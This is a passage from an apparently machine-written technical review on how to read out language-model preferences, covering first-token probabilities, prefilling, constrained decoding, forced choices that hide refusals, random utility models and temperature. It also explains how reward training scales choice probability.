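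Written text is the natural standard for judging what a user will see, but it can hide differences that token probabilities reveal. When Guo and colleagues let the models write their forecasts, Qwen3 14B gave the number 70 for 232 of 240 passages. The researchers better predicted which questions the reader would get right when they supplied the start of the answer and took a probability-weighted average of the permitted numbers. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (2026) compares the two readouts on models trained to predict behavior, and recommends using token probabilities to rank outcomes while keeping written explanations for users.

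### Short and long answers

Even a correctly classified answer may depend on how much the model writes. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested five families of models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, a woman must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosure is linked to values such as honesty and courage, and silence to values such as privacy.

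In the short version, the models chose an action. Nair and Wang converted the choices into a score for each of 301 values, using an algorithm designed to rate players in team games. In the long version, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that tended to appear earlier scored higher.

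The two sets of scores were weakly correlated, though training the models to follow instructions and human preferences improved the correlation modestly. A model's choice of a letter therefore may not show which values it will emphasize in an essay.

However, the weak correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the models' preferences changed. The scores come from different procedures, and noise in either one would lower the correlation. Even among the long answers, value scores from different numbers of arguments were only weakly correlated. And because Nair and Wang compared scores for values, their results don't show how often a model that picks one action in a short answer would recommend the other in a long one.

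## Restricting the model to begin with its answer

The first-token readout would match the written answers if every reply started with the model's choice, so researchers often try to make the model begin with its answer. They can tell it to reply with a letter, write the start of its reply for it, or block every token except the valid options. These methods make the two readouts agree more, but partly by changing what is measured.

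### Three remedies

The simplest remedy is an instruction such as "Please answer only with A or B". The model can ignore it, and Wang and colleagues still found some mismatch even with strict wording. The researcher also learns only how the model answers the question with that instruction attached. A user who asks without it might get a different choice as well as a longer reply.

The second remedy is called prefilling. The researcher adds words such as "The correct option is:" directly after the marker that starts the model's reply, and the model continues as though it had written them. The researcher then reads the probability of each answer letter as the next token. This gives P(A | h) for one opening h that the researcher chose, not for the mix of openings the model would use by itself. The wording can also change the question. "The correct option is:" implies that one outcome is correct,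 which makes little sense when the question is whether the model prefers a kayak or a horse.

Blocking sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the rest before the decoder picks a token. If only "A" and "B" remain, their rescaled probabilities are the first-token readout. Blocking therefore guarantees a valid answer, but it can't correct a misleading first-token readout.

The table shows the remedies applied to the earlier example, in which the model starts 10% of its replies with a letter and the rest with "I would choose".

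| Method | What it measures | Share choosing the kayak |
|---|---|---|
| Free reply | All openings, weighted by how often the model uses them | 25% |
| Instruction | The same, but for a longer prompt | Unknown until the researcher runs it |
| Prefilling with "I would choose" | One opening | 20% |
| Blocking | Only replies that start with a letter | 70% |

Prefilling comes close to the free reply here because the researcher happened to choose the model's usual opening.

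Blocking is harder to interpret when an option is more than one token long, because the software checks one token at a time. Suppose the valid replies are "A kayak" and "The horse". The model begins with "A" 30% of the time and with "The" 10% of the time. After "A" it usually writes something like "A difficult choice", so "kayak" follows only 10% of the time, while "horse" follows "The" 90% of the time. Without blocking, the model writes "A kayak" in 3% of replies and "The horse" in 9%, so it chooses the horse three times as often as the kayak. With blocking, the software picks "A" three times in four and then has to continue with "kayak", so the kayak is chosen three times as often as the horse.

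*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a similar example with three valid strings that the model would produce equally often. Blocking invalid tokens gives one string half the probability and the other two a quarter each. According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), the distortion can become large when the valid tokens had little probability before blocking. Single-token option letters avoid the problem.

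Many systems offer blocking as "structured output", which forces the whole reply to fit a template. A survey researcher might require a reply of the form {"answer_option": ...}, with only the listed options allowed in the gap. At each position before the gap, only one token fits the template, so the decoder outputs it even if the model assigns it a low probability. Structured output is therefore in effect prefilling up to the gap, followed by blocking within it.

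### Prefilling on questions with correct answers

Cappelletti and colleagues tested prefilling on eight chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 14 multiple-choice tests on subjects such as science, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning. They started each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" and compared the letter probabilities with those from an ordinary first-token readout. They also tried adding an instruction to answer only with one of the options.

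The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the ordinary readout. The figures for the instruction come from averaging the scores reported for each test. The last two columns show how often the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was an option letter on MMLU, the exam questions described earlier.

| Model | Instruction | Prefilling | Letter on top, ordinary | Letter on top, prefilled |
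|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.8 | +6.0 | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | −1.2 | +2.4 | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 7B | +8.0 | +14.9 | 0% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | +23.1 | +25.9 | 0% | 99.2% |
| Zephyr 7B | −4.0 | +3.4 | 65.8% | 89.9% |
| Ministral 8B | −4.0 | +1.8 | 37.1% | 55.3% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | −4.1 | +3.0 | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | +3.7 | +7.3 | 10.7% | 41.2% |

Prefilling improved the average for every model, while the instruction helped four and hurt four. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, and the instruction alone produced most of that gain. Both Gemma models had been starting their replies with "The". Even with prefilling, Phi-4's top token was not a letter on most MMLU questions.

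Prefilling also made a letter less likely to be part of a sentence. When Llama 3.1 8B put a letter first on MMLU, about 42 different tokens could follow it without prefilling, compared with about five with prefilling.

A low probability on the letters doesn't always make the readout wrong. On SciQ, a science test, a letter was Llama 3.1 8B's top token for only 2.4% of questions, but comparing the letters' probabilities still gave the right answer 97.1% of the time. For Gemma 2 9B, a letter was never the top token, and the same comparison gave the right answer only 31.8% of the time. Prefilling raised this to 98.3%. Without the answer key, a researcher could not have told which model's readout to trust.

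Preference questions have no correct answer to check against. If prefilling raises a model's preference for the horse from 30% to 80%, the two numbers alone don't show which is closer to what the model would write on its own. The researcher can check against free replies, but this requires collecting the text that prefilling was supposed to replace, at least for a sample of questions.

Cappelletti and colleagues compared prefilling with free replies that another language model matched to the answer options. Accuracy was similar on most tests, though prefilling was less accurate on mathematics and on a set of harder science questions. Two methods with similar accuracy can still choose different answers, and if each scores 70%, they could disagree on as many as 60% of the questions.

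The wording of the opening matters more on some tests than on others. Cappelletti and colleagues tried ten versions, from "I choose:" to long sentences about careful reflection. On MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten was below one percentage point for every model. On Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions and probably the closest of the 14 tests to a preference study, it ranged from 2.8 to 9.0 points across models. Some tests without moral content also varied by several points, so the moral content may not be the cause. A preference measured with a single prefilled opening could depend heavily on its wording.

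### Comparing eight methods on survey questions

The largest comparison of these methods is by Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*. They generated 32 million simulated answers to four political surveys, using eight methods and ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. The ten include two Qwen models counted twice, once with reasoning switched on and once with it off. Three of the surveys asked how people had voted in American or German elections, and the fourth asked Americans about social change. Each prompt gave a real respondent's details, such as age and party, and the model had to predict that person's answer.

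Three methods used token probabilities: the ordinary first-token readout, a version that blocked other tokens, and a version that started the reply with "My answer is". Three required structured output: an option, reasoning followed by an option, or a probability for each option. The last two had the model write freely and then classify its own text, either as one option or as a set of probabilities.

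The first four columns of numbers are regression coefficients that show how much each method changed the F1 score relative to the ordinary first-token readout, holding the model and the option format constant. F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1, calculated here so that rare and common answers count equally. The last column shows how well the answers of the larger models (32 to 70 billion parameters) agreed when the options appeared as letters or full text, in normal or reversed order. It uses Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

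| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 | Agreement across formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | baseline | baseline | baseline | baseline | 0.27 |
| First token, others blocked | +0.082 | +0.051 | +0.066 | −0.032 | 0.53 |
| "My answer is" | +0.013 | +0.069 | +0.059 | −0.021 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +0.148 | +0.242 | +0.218 | +0.015 | 0.74 |
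| Restricted, reasoning first | +0.138 | +0.219 | +0.196 | +0.052 | 0.69 |
| Restricted, stated probabilities | +0.118 | +0.233 | +0.216 | +0.011 | 0.60 |
| Open text, then classified | +0.127 | +0.215 | +0.184 | +0.037 | 0.76 |
| Open text, then probabilities | +0.114 | +0.212 | +0.177 | +0.018 | 0.69 |

Restricted choice did best on all three voting surveys. Classified open text did almost as well but required much more computation. Differences on the attitude survey were small. Part of the advantage over token-probability methods came from valid formatting, because those methods produced more invalid answers, which Ahnert and colleagues counted as wrong.

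The prefilled opening helped much less here than on the tests used by Cappelletti and colleagues. The studies differ in too many ways to say why, but gains on exam questions don't guarantee gains on opinion questions.

The first-token method with blocking did worse than restricted choice on every survey, so blocking alone doesn't explain the success of restricted choice. The template or its instructions probably helped. Ahnert and colleagues suggest that restricted formats resemble chat models' training tasks. However, restriction didn't make small models consistent. For models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, agreement across formats was only 0.18 with restricted choice and 0.20 with classified open text.

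These accuracy scores compare models with human respondents, so they don't show which method best captures what a model itself tends to choose. For example, one survey respondent in California was a strong Democrat who reported voting for Trump. A method that made the model answer "Clinton" would score lower on accuracy, even if the model gave that answer every time in every format. The agreement figures are more relevant to preference research because they compare a model's answers only with each other. But the models were still predicting other people's choices, and Ahnert and colleagues leave open whether the results apply to studies of the models themselves.

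### Refusals that become choices

All three remedies can turn a refusal or a "no preference" into a choice, which is the main objection to them. In the kayak example, the first-token readout stayed at 70% when some replies opened with "I can't choose". Even if the model declined in 99% of its replies and divided the rest as before, blocking would still give 70% and prefilling with "I would choose" would still give 20%.

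Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found models that behaved much like this. They gave ten models the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral choice. When not told to pick an option, Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer. An early Mistral 7B gave valid answers most often, 75.8% of the time.

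Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the invalid replies. In 95 of them, the model said it couldn't express an opinion. In 63 it argued for both sides and in 22 for one side, but only six were outright refusals. Forcing the model to answer with a letter discards this information. Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model picks a side only under pressure, researchers shouldn't draw conclusions about it from that choice.

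When instructed to pick an option, the same Mistral model always did, while the two GPT-4 models rarely or never did. An instruction can therefore remove refusals in one model and leave them visible in another, whereas blocking would have removed them all.

The format can also reverse an answer. In another experiment, Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to write about each statement, for example in a blog post, and to take a clear stance. On about one statement in three, each model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement changed in the other direction. Since the models were told to take a side in both formats, neutrality can't explain these reversals.

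Refusals depend on the subject too. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that models refused more often when the prompt didn't force an answer. With such a prompt, Llama 3 8B refused 55% of the time when asked to judge whether text was offensive. The wording made little difference when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Restricting the model to begin with its answer is therefore likely to hide more refusals on questions about values than on the exam questions researchers often use to test the method.

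Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, applied the objection to a well-known result from Mazeika and colleagues, who had used forced choices to show that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on the country. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two rating scales. It chose "No preference" in every comparison when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but favored some countries over others when the scale had none. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates, but the contrast between the two scales doesn't depend on that difference.

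### Whether a forced choice reveals a ranking

The reply to this objection is that a model can rank outcomes consistently and still decline to state the ranking. A person who says they don't mind whether they get tea or coffee may take tea nine times out of ten. If a model picks the same outcome whichever letter labels it, the choice isn't arbitrary, even if the model would decline to choose when allowed to. Forced choices would then show what a model does when it has to choose, including preferences it wouldn't volunteer in a free reply.

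One test is to add a neutral option and see whether the remaining choices change. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) did this in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* with ten open models on five tests of social bias, generating 25 replies per prompt and swapping the order of the options. They measured the gap between how often a model chose each side, from 0 for an even split to 100 for always choosing the same side. The table shows their results on gender for Llama 3.1 70B. The gaps in the last column leave out neutral replies.

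| Test | Chose "Prefer not to answer" | Gap, two options | Gap, neutral option added |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 2.2% | 61.0 | 60.8 |
| RedditBias | 19.9% | 74.6 | 80.4 |
| DecodingTrust (toxicity) | 24.4% | 95.2 | 96.6 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 91.9% | 77.4 | 32.6 |
| BBQ | 92.6% | 26.0 | 14.4 |

On the first three tests, the model chose the neutral option in up to a quarter of its replies and otherwise chose much as before. On the last two, it nearly always declined, and the gap among its few remaining choices was much smaller. All but one of the other models also had smaller gaps on BBQ, but their results on DiscrimEvalGen were mixed. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that volunteered choices closely match forced ones. Their data best supports this where refusals are uncommon, but the objection also matters least there. The few volunteered choices on BBQ may be unrepresentative, so they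 don't show whether forcing created the larger gap.

Making a model begin with its answer can also weaken a preference. The models in the table reasoned step by step before replying. When Marcuzzi and colleagues removed the reasoning and ended the prompt with "My answer would be:", Llama 3.1 70B's gap on RedditBias fell from 75 to 22. Other studies have found effects in both directions, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the direction of forced choice's effect as disputed.

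Mahajan and colleagues provide better evidence that forced choices can reveal a ranking when neutral answers are common. They had 24 models compare values in the abstract, and the models answered "equal preference" or "depends" in 48% to 100% of comparisons when those answers were allowed. The researchers ranked 16 values using only the comparisons in which a model chose one value, then compared this ranking with one based on forced choices in detailed dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 when the abstract comparisons were also forced.

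The forced choices in the dilemmas therefore contained information about which values the model favored, while forcing the abstract comparisons mostly added noise. Also allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models, because too few choices remained to build a reliable ranking. Mahajan and colleagues had to exclude models that were neutral more than 99% of the time. GPT-4o's ranking of countries has the same problem. The model made no choices unless forced to, so there was nothing to compare the forced ranking with.

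## Temperature and choice probability as a measure of preference strength

A forced choice may show which of two outcomes a model prefers, but researchers often want to know how strong the preference is, and the obvious measure is the choice probability. If a model picks a kayak over a horse 90% of the time, and a kayak over a bicycle only 60% of the time, the first preference seems stronger. Mazeika and colleagues similarly averaged how decisively each model chose across many pairs. They found that larger models were more decisive and took this as a sign that those models rank a wider range of outcomes.

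The step from probability to strength needs three premises:

1. The probability of choosing an option rises with the gap between its logit and the other option's logit.
2. The logit gap is proportional to the difference in value between the options.
3. The proportion is the same for every question and every model in the comparison.

The softmax formula guarantees the first premise when a model answers immediately. It also shows that log-odds are a better unit of strength than percentages. A 90% choice has log-odds of 2.20 and a 60% choice has log-odds of 0.41, so if the other premises held, the difference in value would be 5.4 times as large for the 90% choice. The step from 90% to 99% would be slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%. Sampling is a poor way to detect the step from 90% to 99%, because a model that chooses an option 90% of the time has about a one in eight chance of choosing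 it in all of 20 samples.

The second and third premises are claims about how models behave, and they need evidence.

### Sampling as a random utility model

Economists have a standard way to describe people who choose inconsistently. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling is exactly such a model, in a form that the economist Daniel McFadden introduced in 1972. The total for token i is

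U(i) = z(i) + T × ε(i)

where z(i) is the logit, T is the temperature and ε(i) is an independent random draw from the standard Gumbel distribution. A draw from that distribution falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Always picking the token with the highest total gives the same probabilities as softmax:

1. Token i wins if ε(j) is less than ε(i) + (z(i) − z(j))/T for every other token j.
2. For a given ε(i), the probability of this is the product of the Gumbel probabilities for all the other tokens.
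3. Multiply that product by the probability density of ε(i). The terms combine into exp(−ε(i)) × exp(−K × exp(−ε(i))), where K is the sum of exp((z(j) − z(i))/T) over all tokens, including i.
4. Adding up over every possible ε(i) gives 1/K, which is the softmax probability of token i.

Temperature therefore sets the amount of noise. The table shows how often a model choosing between two options picks the one with the higher logit.

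| Logit gap | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 69% | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 98% | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 99.97% | 98% | 88% |

When a model chooses between two options whose logits differ by 2, it picks the higher one with probability 98% at temperature 0.5, 88% at temperature 1 and 73% at temperature 2, although the network computes the same logits each time. An 88% choice could come from a gap of 2 at temperature 1 or a gap of 4 at temperature 2, so a researcher can infer little about preference strength from a choice probability without knowing the temperature.

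The equivalence holds for any softmax, including one that selects between "the" and "a" in a recipe, so it doesn't show that logits measure value. In a study of people, the noise stands for everything the economist can't observe, such as a passing mood. When a language model answers with one token, the noise comes instead from the decoder's random number generator, after the network has computed the logits. A 60–40 split at that token is therefore no evidence that the network evaluated the options differently from one run to the next.

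### A test with investment portfolios

To connect logits with values, Buchanan and Foster assume that

z(i) = κ × V(i) + c

where V(i) is the option's value, c is the same for all tokens in a given prompt, and κ (kappa) is the scale, which converts value into logits. The second premise says that this equation holds, and the third says that κ doesn't change. Dividing by the temperature shows that only κ/T affects the choice, so a model with twice the scale behaves like the same model at half the temperature.

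The researchers tested twelve models in June 2026, none of which reasoned before answering in the main experiment. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by expected return (2% to 18%) and standard deviation (10% to 55%), and the model had to pick one. The researchers read the logits of the seven downloadable models. For the five that companies host, they relied mostly on samples, typically 20 to 50 per prompt.

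They then fitted a simple formula for value,

V = μ − β × (μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Value is in percentage points of return, which gives κ a concrete meaning: it is the increase in the logit for each extra point of value.

Before fitting the formula, Buchanan and Foster ran six tests of whether the choices were consistent enough for such an interpretation. All twelve models got perfect scores on two. When one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk, every model gave it the higher probability. And when the researchers gradually changed a portfolio the model ranked below a reference portfolio into one it ranked above it, the preference always switched at some point. The table gives the other four scores, each with a maximum of 1, and the estimates of κ and β.

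| Model | Probability on letters | Identical options | No cycles | Added option | Scale (κ) | Risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
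| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |

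The first column is the share of probability on the option letters, or the share of sampled replies that gave a valid letter. Most models answered almost entirely within the permitted options. The Llama models were the main exceptions.

In the second column, A and B described the same portfolio, so a perfect model would split its probability evenly between them. Llama 3.1 8B came closest, with a score equivalent to a split of about 58 to 42. Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini put nearly all their probability on one letter. If probability measured preference strength, this result would mean that a model overwhelmingly preferred one of two identical portfolios.

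The researchers corrected for this in the remaining tests by swapping the order of the options and averaging the log-odds. Averaging the percentages instead can identify the preferred option but understate the strength of the preference. Suppose the kayak's value gives it a logit advantage of 1, and whichever option is labeled A gets a bonus of 3. The model picks the kayak 98% of the time when it is A and 12% of the time when it is B. The average of the percentages is 55%, but the average of the log-odds is 1, which corresponds to 73%.

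The "no cycles" column covers sets of three portfolios where a model ranked the first above the second and the second above the third. The score is the share of these sets in which the model also ranked the first above the third. A model that chose at random on the last comparison would score about 0.5, and eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95.

For the "added option" column, the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and higher risk than either original. In a random utility model with Gumbel noise, a bad third option takes some probability from A and B but leaves their ratio unchanged. For a language model, the ratio is certain to stay the same only if the logits for A and B do, and the longer prompt often changed them. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a change in log-odds of about 2.7, enough to turn an even split into 94 to 6. Sampling noise would lower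 the scores of some of the companies' models even if their true ratios never changed.

### Why order was steadier than intensity

Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable while their intensity isn't. Order depends only on the sign of the logit gap, but intensity depends on its size. If a change in the prompt subtracts 2 from a gap of 6, the model still prefers the same option, but the odds of choosing it fall by a factor of more than seven. If the gap were 1, the same change would reverse the preference.

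The effect of position on the downloadable models follows this pattern. Buchanan and Foster counted how often position decided the outcome, meaning that a model chose the same letter in both orders.

| Type of comparison | Average log-odds, corrected for position | Position decided the choice |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 6.1 | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 4.2 | 14% |
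| Portfolios of about equal value | 1.8 | 42% |

None of the 1,260 comparisons in the first row failed. Position still affected the logits, but never enough to change the choice.

Part of the contrast between order and intensity comes from how the researchers scored the tests. A model passes a test of order if the gap has the right sign, and many gaps were large. In the tests with identical or added options, any change in the log-odds lowers the score.

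Those last two scores also depend on the model's scale. A model with small logits can't show a large change in log-odds, so it scores well almost regardless of what happens to its values. Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest scale and the best score for the added option, while Gemma 4 has the largest scale and the worst score. Converting each model's average score into a change in log-odds and dividing by κ gives a rough comparison in units of value. On that basis, the added option shifted the comparison by about 1.8 points of return for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure Gemma 4 was the steadiest of the seven downloadable models. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position explains why the same models tend to do badly with identical options and with an added one, but a large scale could produce the same pattern.

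### How much the scale varies

The estimates of κ for downloadable models run from 0.039 to 1.482, a 38-fold range. In one of Buchanan and Foster's example questions, portfolio A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and portfolio B has 12% and 20%. With the estimates for Gemma 4, their formula gives B an advantage of 5.1 points of value and a 99.95% probability of being chosen. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage is 3.2 points and the probability is 53%. Both models rank B higher, and most of the difference in probability comes from κ. With Gemma 4's κ, Llama's 3.2-point advantage would produce a probability of 99%.

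Choice data can't show whether Gemma 4 has a stronger preference for money than Llama does or just produces larger logits. Doubling every value and halving κ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so fixing the unit of value at one point of return is a convention. Economists face the same problem when they compare the strength of two people's preferences.

The problem also affects the finding that larger models are more decisive. Qwen 3 14B and Qwen 3 8B have nearly the same β, so they make similar trade-offs between risk and return, but the 14B model's scale is twice as large. If one portfolio is better by 5 points, the estimates imply that the 14B model picks it 96% of the time and the 8B model 83% of the time. The larger model would look more decisive even though both assign the portfolios almost the same values.

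Comparing questions within one model avoids that problem, and the evidence for the strength argument is better there. The formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the downloadable models' logit gaps, so larger gaps went with larger differences in fitted value. However, Buchanan and Foster had selected those portfolio pairs to make the estimates precise, and the formula explained only 48% to 71% with randomly selected pairs. We would expect some of that drop if the portfolios within the random pairs differed less from each other, but the fitted values still don't account for 29% to 52% of the variation in those gaps.

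The scale also varied with the questions. For all seven models, it was 7% to 47% higher with the random pairs than with the selected ones. This may be because logit gaps level off as the difference in value grows, which would make the scale look smaller on questions with large differences. Paraphrasing the prompt lowered Qwen 3 8B's scale from 0.31 to 0.19. When the researchers had four models explain their reasoning first, the scale rose for all four, with increases ranging from 4% for Gemma 2 to nearly fivefold for Llama 3.1 8B. A 90% choice under one wording may therefore reflect a smaller difference in value than an 80% choice under another.

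Using ratios is one way to avoid the changing scale. Buchanan and Foster calculate β by dividing the effect of risk on the logits by the effect of return. Both effects contain κ, so it cancels. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues used the same idea in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) to estimate how much models would pay for hotel amenities. They had three language models choose a room from each of 240 pairs and fitted a random utility model to the answers. They set the temperature to 0, so the noise in the fitted model represents whatever the listed features don't explain, rather than random sampling.

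| Model | Effect of price on choice | Effect of club access on choice | Implied price of club access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.17 | 1.94 | HK$1,874 |
| GPT-4o | −3.12 | 3.72 | HK$1,349 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −13.25 | 9.94 | HK$849 |

Club access had five times as large an effect on Gemini's choices as on Llama's, but Gemini would pay less than half as much for it. Someone who compared only the effects would wrongly conclude that Gemini would pay more.

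Ratios can also change with the prompt. When Reusens and colleagues cut the description of the club's breakfast and cocktails, Llama's price for access fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. Llama 3.1 8B's β in the portfolio study ranged from 0.0002 to 0.0091 across three wordings. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either directly or as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The rankings from different tasks had an average correlation of 0.96, but for the typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their values was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. Some of this difference may be estimation error, since the figure compares the highest and lowest of five estimates, and such ratios become unstable when an outcome's value is close to zero. A change in scale alone can't explain the difference,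 because it would cancel out of the ratio.

### How training sets the scale

Buchanan and Foster also showed that a developer can choose the scale. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to match a target logit gap of κ times the difference in value for each pair of portfolios. Three versions had the same target for risk aversion but different targets for κ. The last column below applies the random utility formula to a pair that differs by one point of value.

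| Target κ | κ after training | Score with an added option | Chance of choosing an option worth one point more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.948 | 73% |
| 2 | 2.003 | 0.857 | 88% |
| 4 | 3.991 | 0.496 | 98% |

These are the same percentages that a logit gap of 2 gives at temperatures 2, 1 and 0.5. The researchers trained all three versions to value the portfolios identically, and the difference in decisiveness came from a number they set in the training program.

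Ordinary chat models don't go through this kind of training, but a common method has a similar effect. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. To keep the model from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the original ones. For a single prompt, training then tries to maximize

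Σ p(y) × r(y) − λ × Σ p(y) × log(p(y)/p₀(y))

The sums run over all possible replies y. The original model gives a reply the probability p₀(y), the trained model gives it p(y), r(y) is its reward, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The best possible p follows in a few steps:

1. Raising p(y) slightly changes the total at a rate of r(y) − λ × log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − λ.
2. At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every reply. Otherwise, moving some probability from a reply with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total.
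3. Setting all the rates equal and rearranging gives log p(y) = log p₀(y) + r(y)/λ + k, where k is the same for every reply.
4. Subtracting the equation for reply B from the one for reply A removes k:

log(p(A)/p(B)) = log(p₀(A)/p₀(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/λ

The new log-odds are the original log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by the penalty weight. Suppose the original model chooses the kayak 60% of the time, and choosing it earns 0.2 more reward than choosing the horse. With a penalty weight of 0.2, the trained model chooses the kayak 80% of the time. With the same original model and rewards, a weight of 0.1 raises this to 92%, and a weight of 0.05 raises it to 99%.

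Training a model on a reward can turn a modest majority among people into near-certainty in the model. Developers often fit the reward to human comparisons using the logistic formula, so that a reward difference of 1 means 73% of raters prefer the first reply. With a penalty weight of 0.1, that difference adds 10 to the log-odds. A model that started at 50–50 would then choose the first reply more than 99.99% of the time.

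Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, and some training uses no KL penalty. Rewards also normally apply to whole replies on many subjects, not to the letters in a preference study. The formula therefore can't predict a particular model's κ. But it does show why some of a very decisive model's decisiveness may come from a low penalty weight or large rewards, since doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving the weight.

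Recent experiments have recorded probabilities becoming more concentrated during training. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) looked at the first word of answers to math problems, typically something like "First" or "Let". The most likely first token steadily gained probability during reinforcement learning. Kim and No point out that the method rewards every token in a successful answer equally. A common opening appears in more successful answers, so training reinforces it more often even if it didn't help.

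They also compared two versions of Gemma 4 31B, the model with the largest scale in the portfolio study. The chat version put almost all its probability on one opening, while the base version, which had no chat training, spread it more widely. The comparison doesn't show which part of the chat training caused the difference.

Another of Kim and No's results gives reason to doubt the second premise. When Qwen 2.5 7B answered math problems, its most likely first token had an average probability of 65%, about 50,000 times that of the 20th most likely. When Kim and No forced the model to start with one or the other, it solved 87.7% of the problems with the top token and 85.4% with the 20th. The logit gap between the two openings was therefore around 11, although the model earned the reward almost as often with either. Opening a math answer isn't the same as answering a preference question, and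 a model may have learned to choose between the letters A and B differently. But the result shows that training can produce a very large logit gap between options that lead to almost the same outcome.

### Why rankings survive a change of temperature

Researchers often check their results by repeating a study at several temperatures. Mazeika and colleagues did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, using a random utility model with Gaussian noise to fit a value for each outcome. The values fitted at different temperatures had correlations above 0.99. For GPT-4o, the number of samples per question mattered more than the temperature.

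That result supports the ranking of outcomes but provides little evidence about preference strength. Dividing every logit gap by the same temperature preserves the sign of each gap and the order of their sizes. In the first table of this section, the gap of 4 has the highest percentage in every column and the gap of 0.4 has the lowest, although the percentages change a great deal. A correlation is also unaffected by a uniform change of scale, so it would be 1 even if halving the temperature exactly doubled all the fitted values.

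Trhlik and colleagues tested whether temperature changed the choices themselves. They had Llama 3.3 70B compare 15 countries on traits such as beauty and democracy at six temperatures from 0 to 1, letting it write some reasoning before each choice. Of 150 tests for a difference between temperatures, 8 were statistically significant, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual 5% threshold. When they varied the writing task instead, 22 of 60 tests were significant. They left out the roughly one in five comparisons where the model's answer changed with the order of the options. Those are probably the closest choices, where temperature would have had the most effect.

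A third check looks at the ranking of models rather than outcomes. *GYROval* tested eleven models on scenarios about cultural values, once at temperature 0 and once at the temperature each company recommends. The order of the models hardly changed on either value scale, with rank correlations of 0.966 and 0.989, and no model's overall score changed significantly. Each score is the share of answers that favor one side across about 112 scenarios, so it can hide changes in individual answers. If raising the temperature moves that share from 98% to 88% on one scenario and from 2% to 12% on another, the average stays at 50%.

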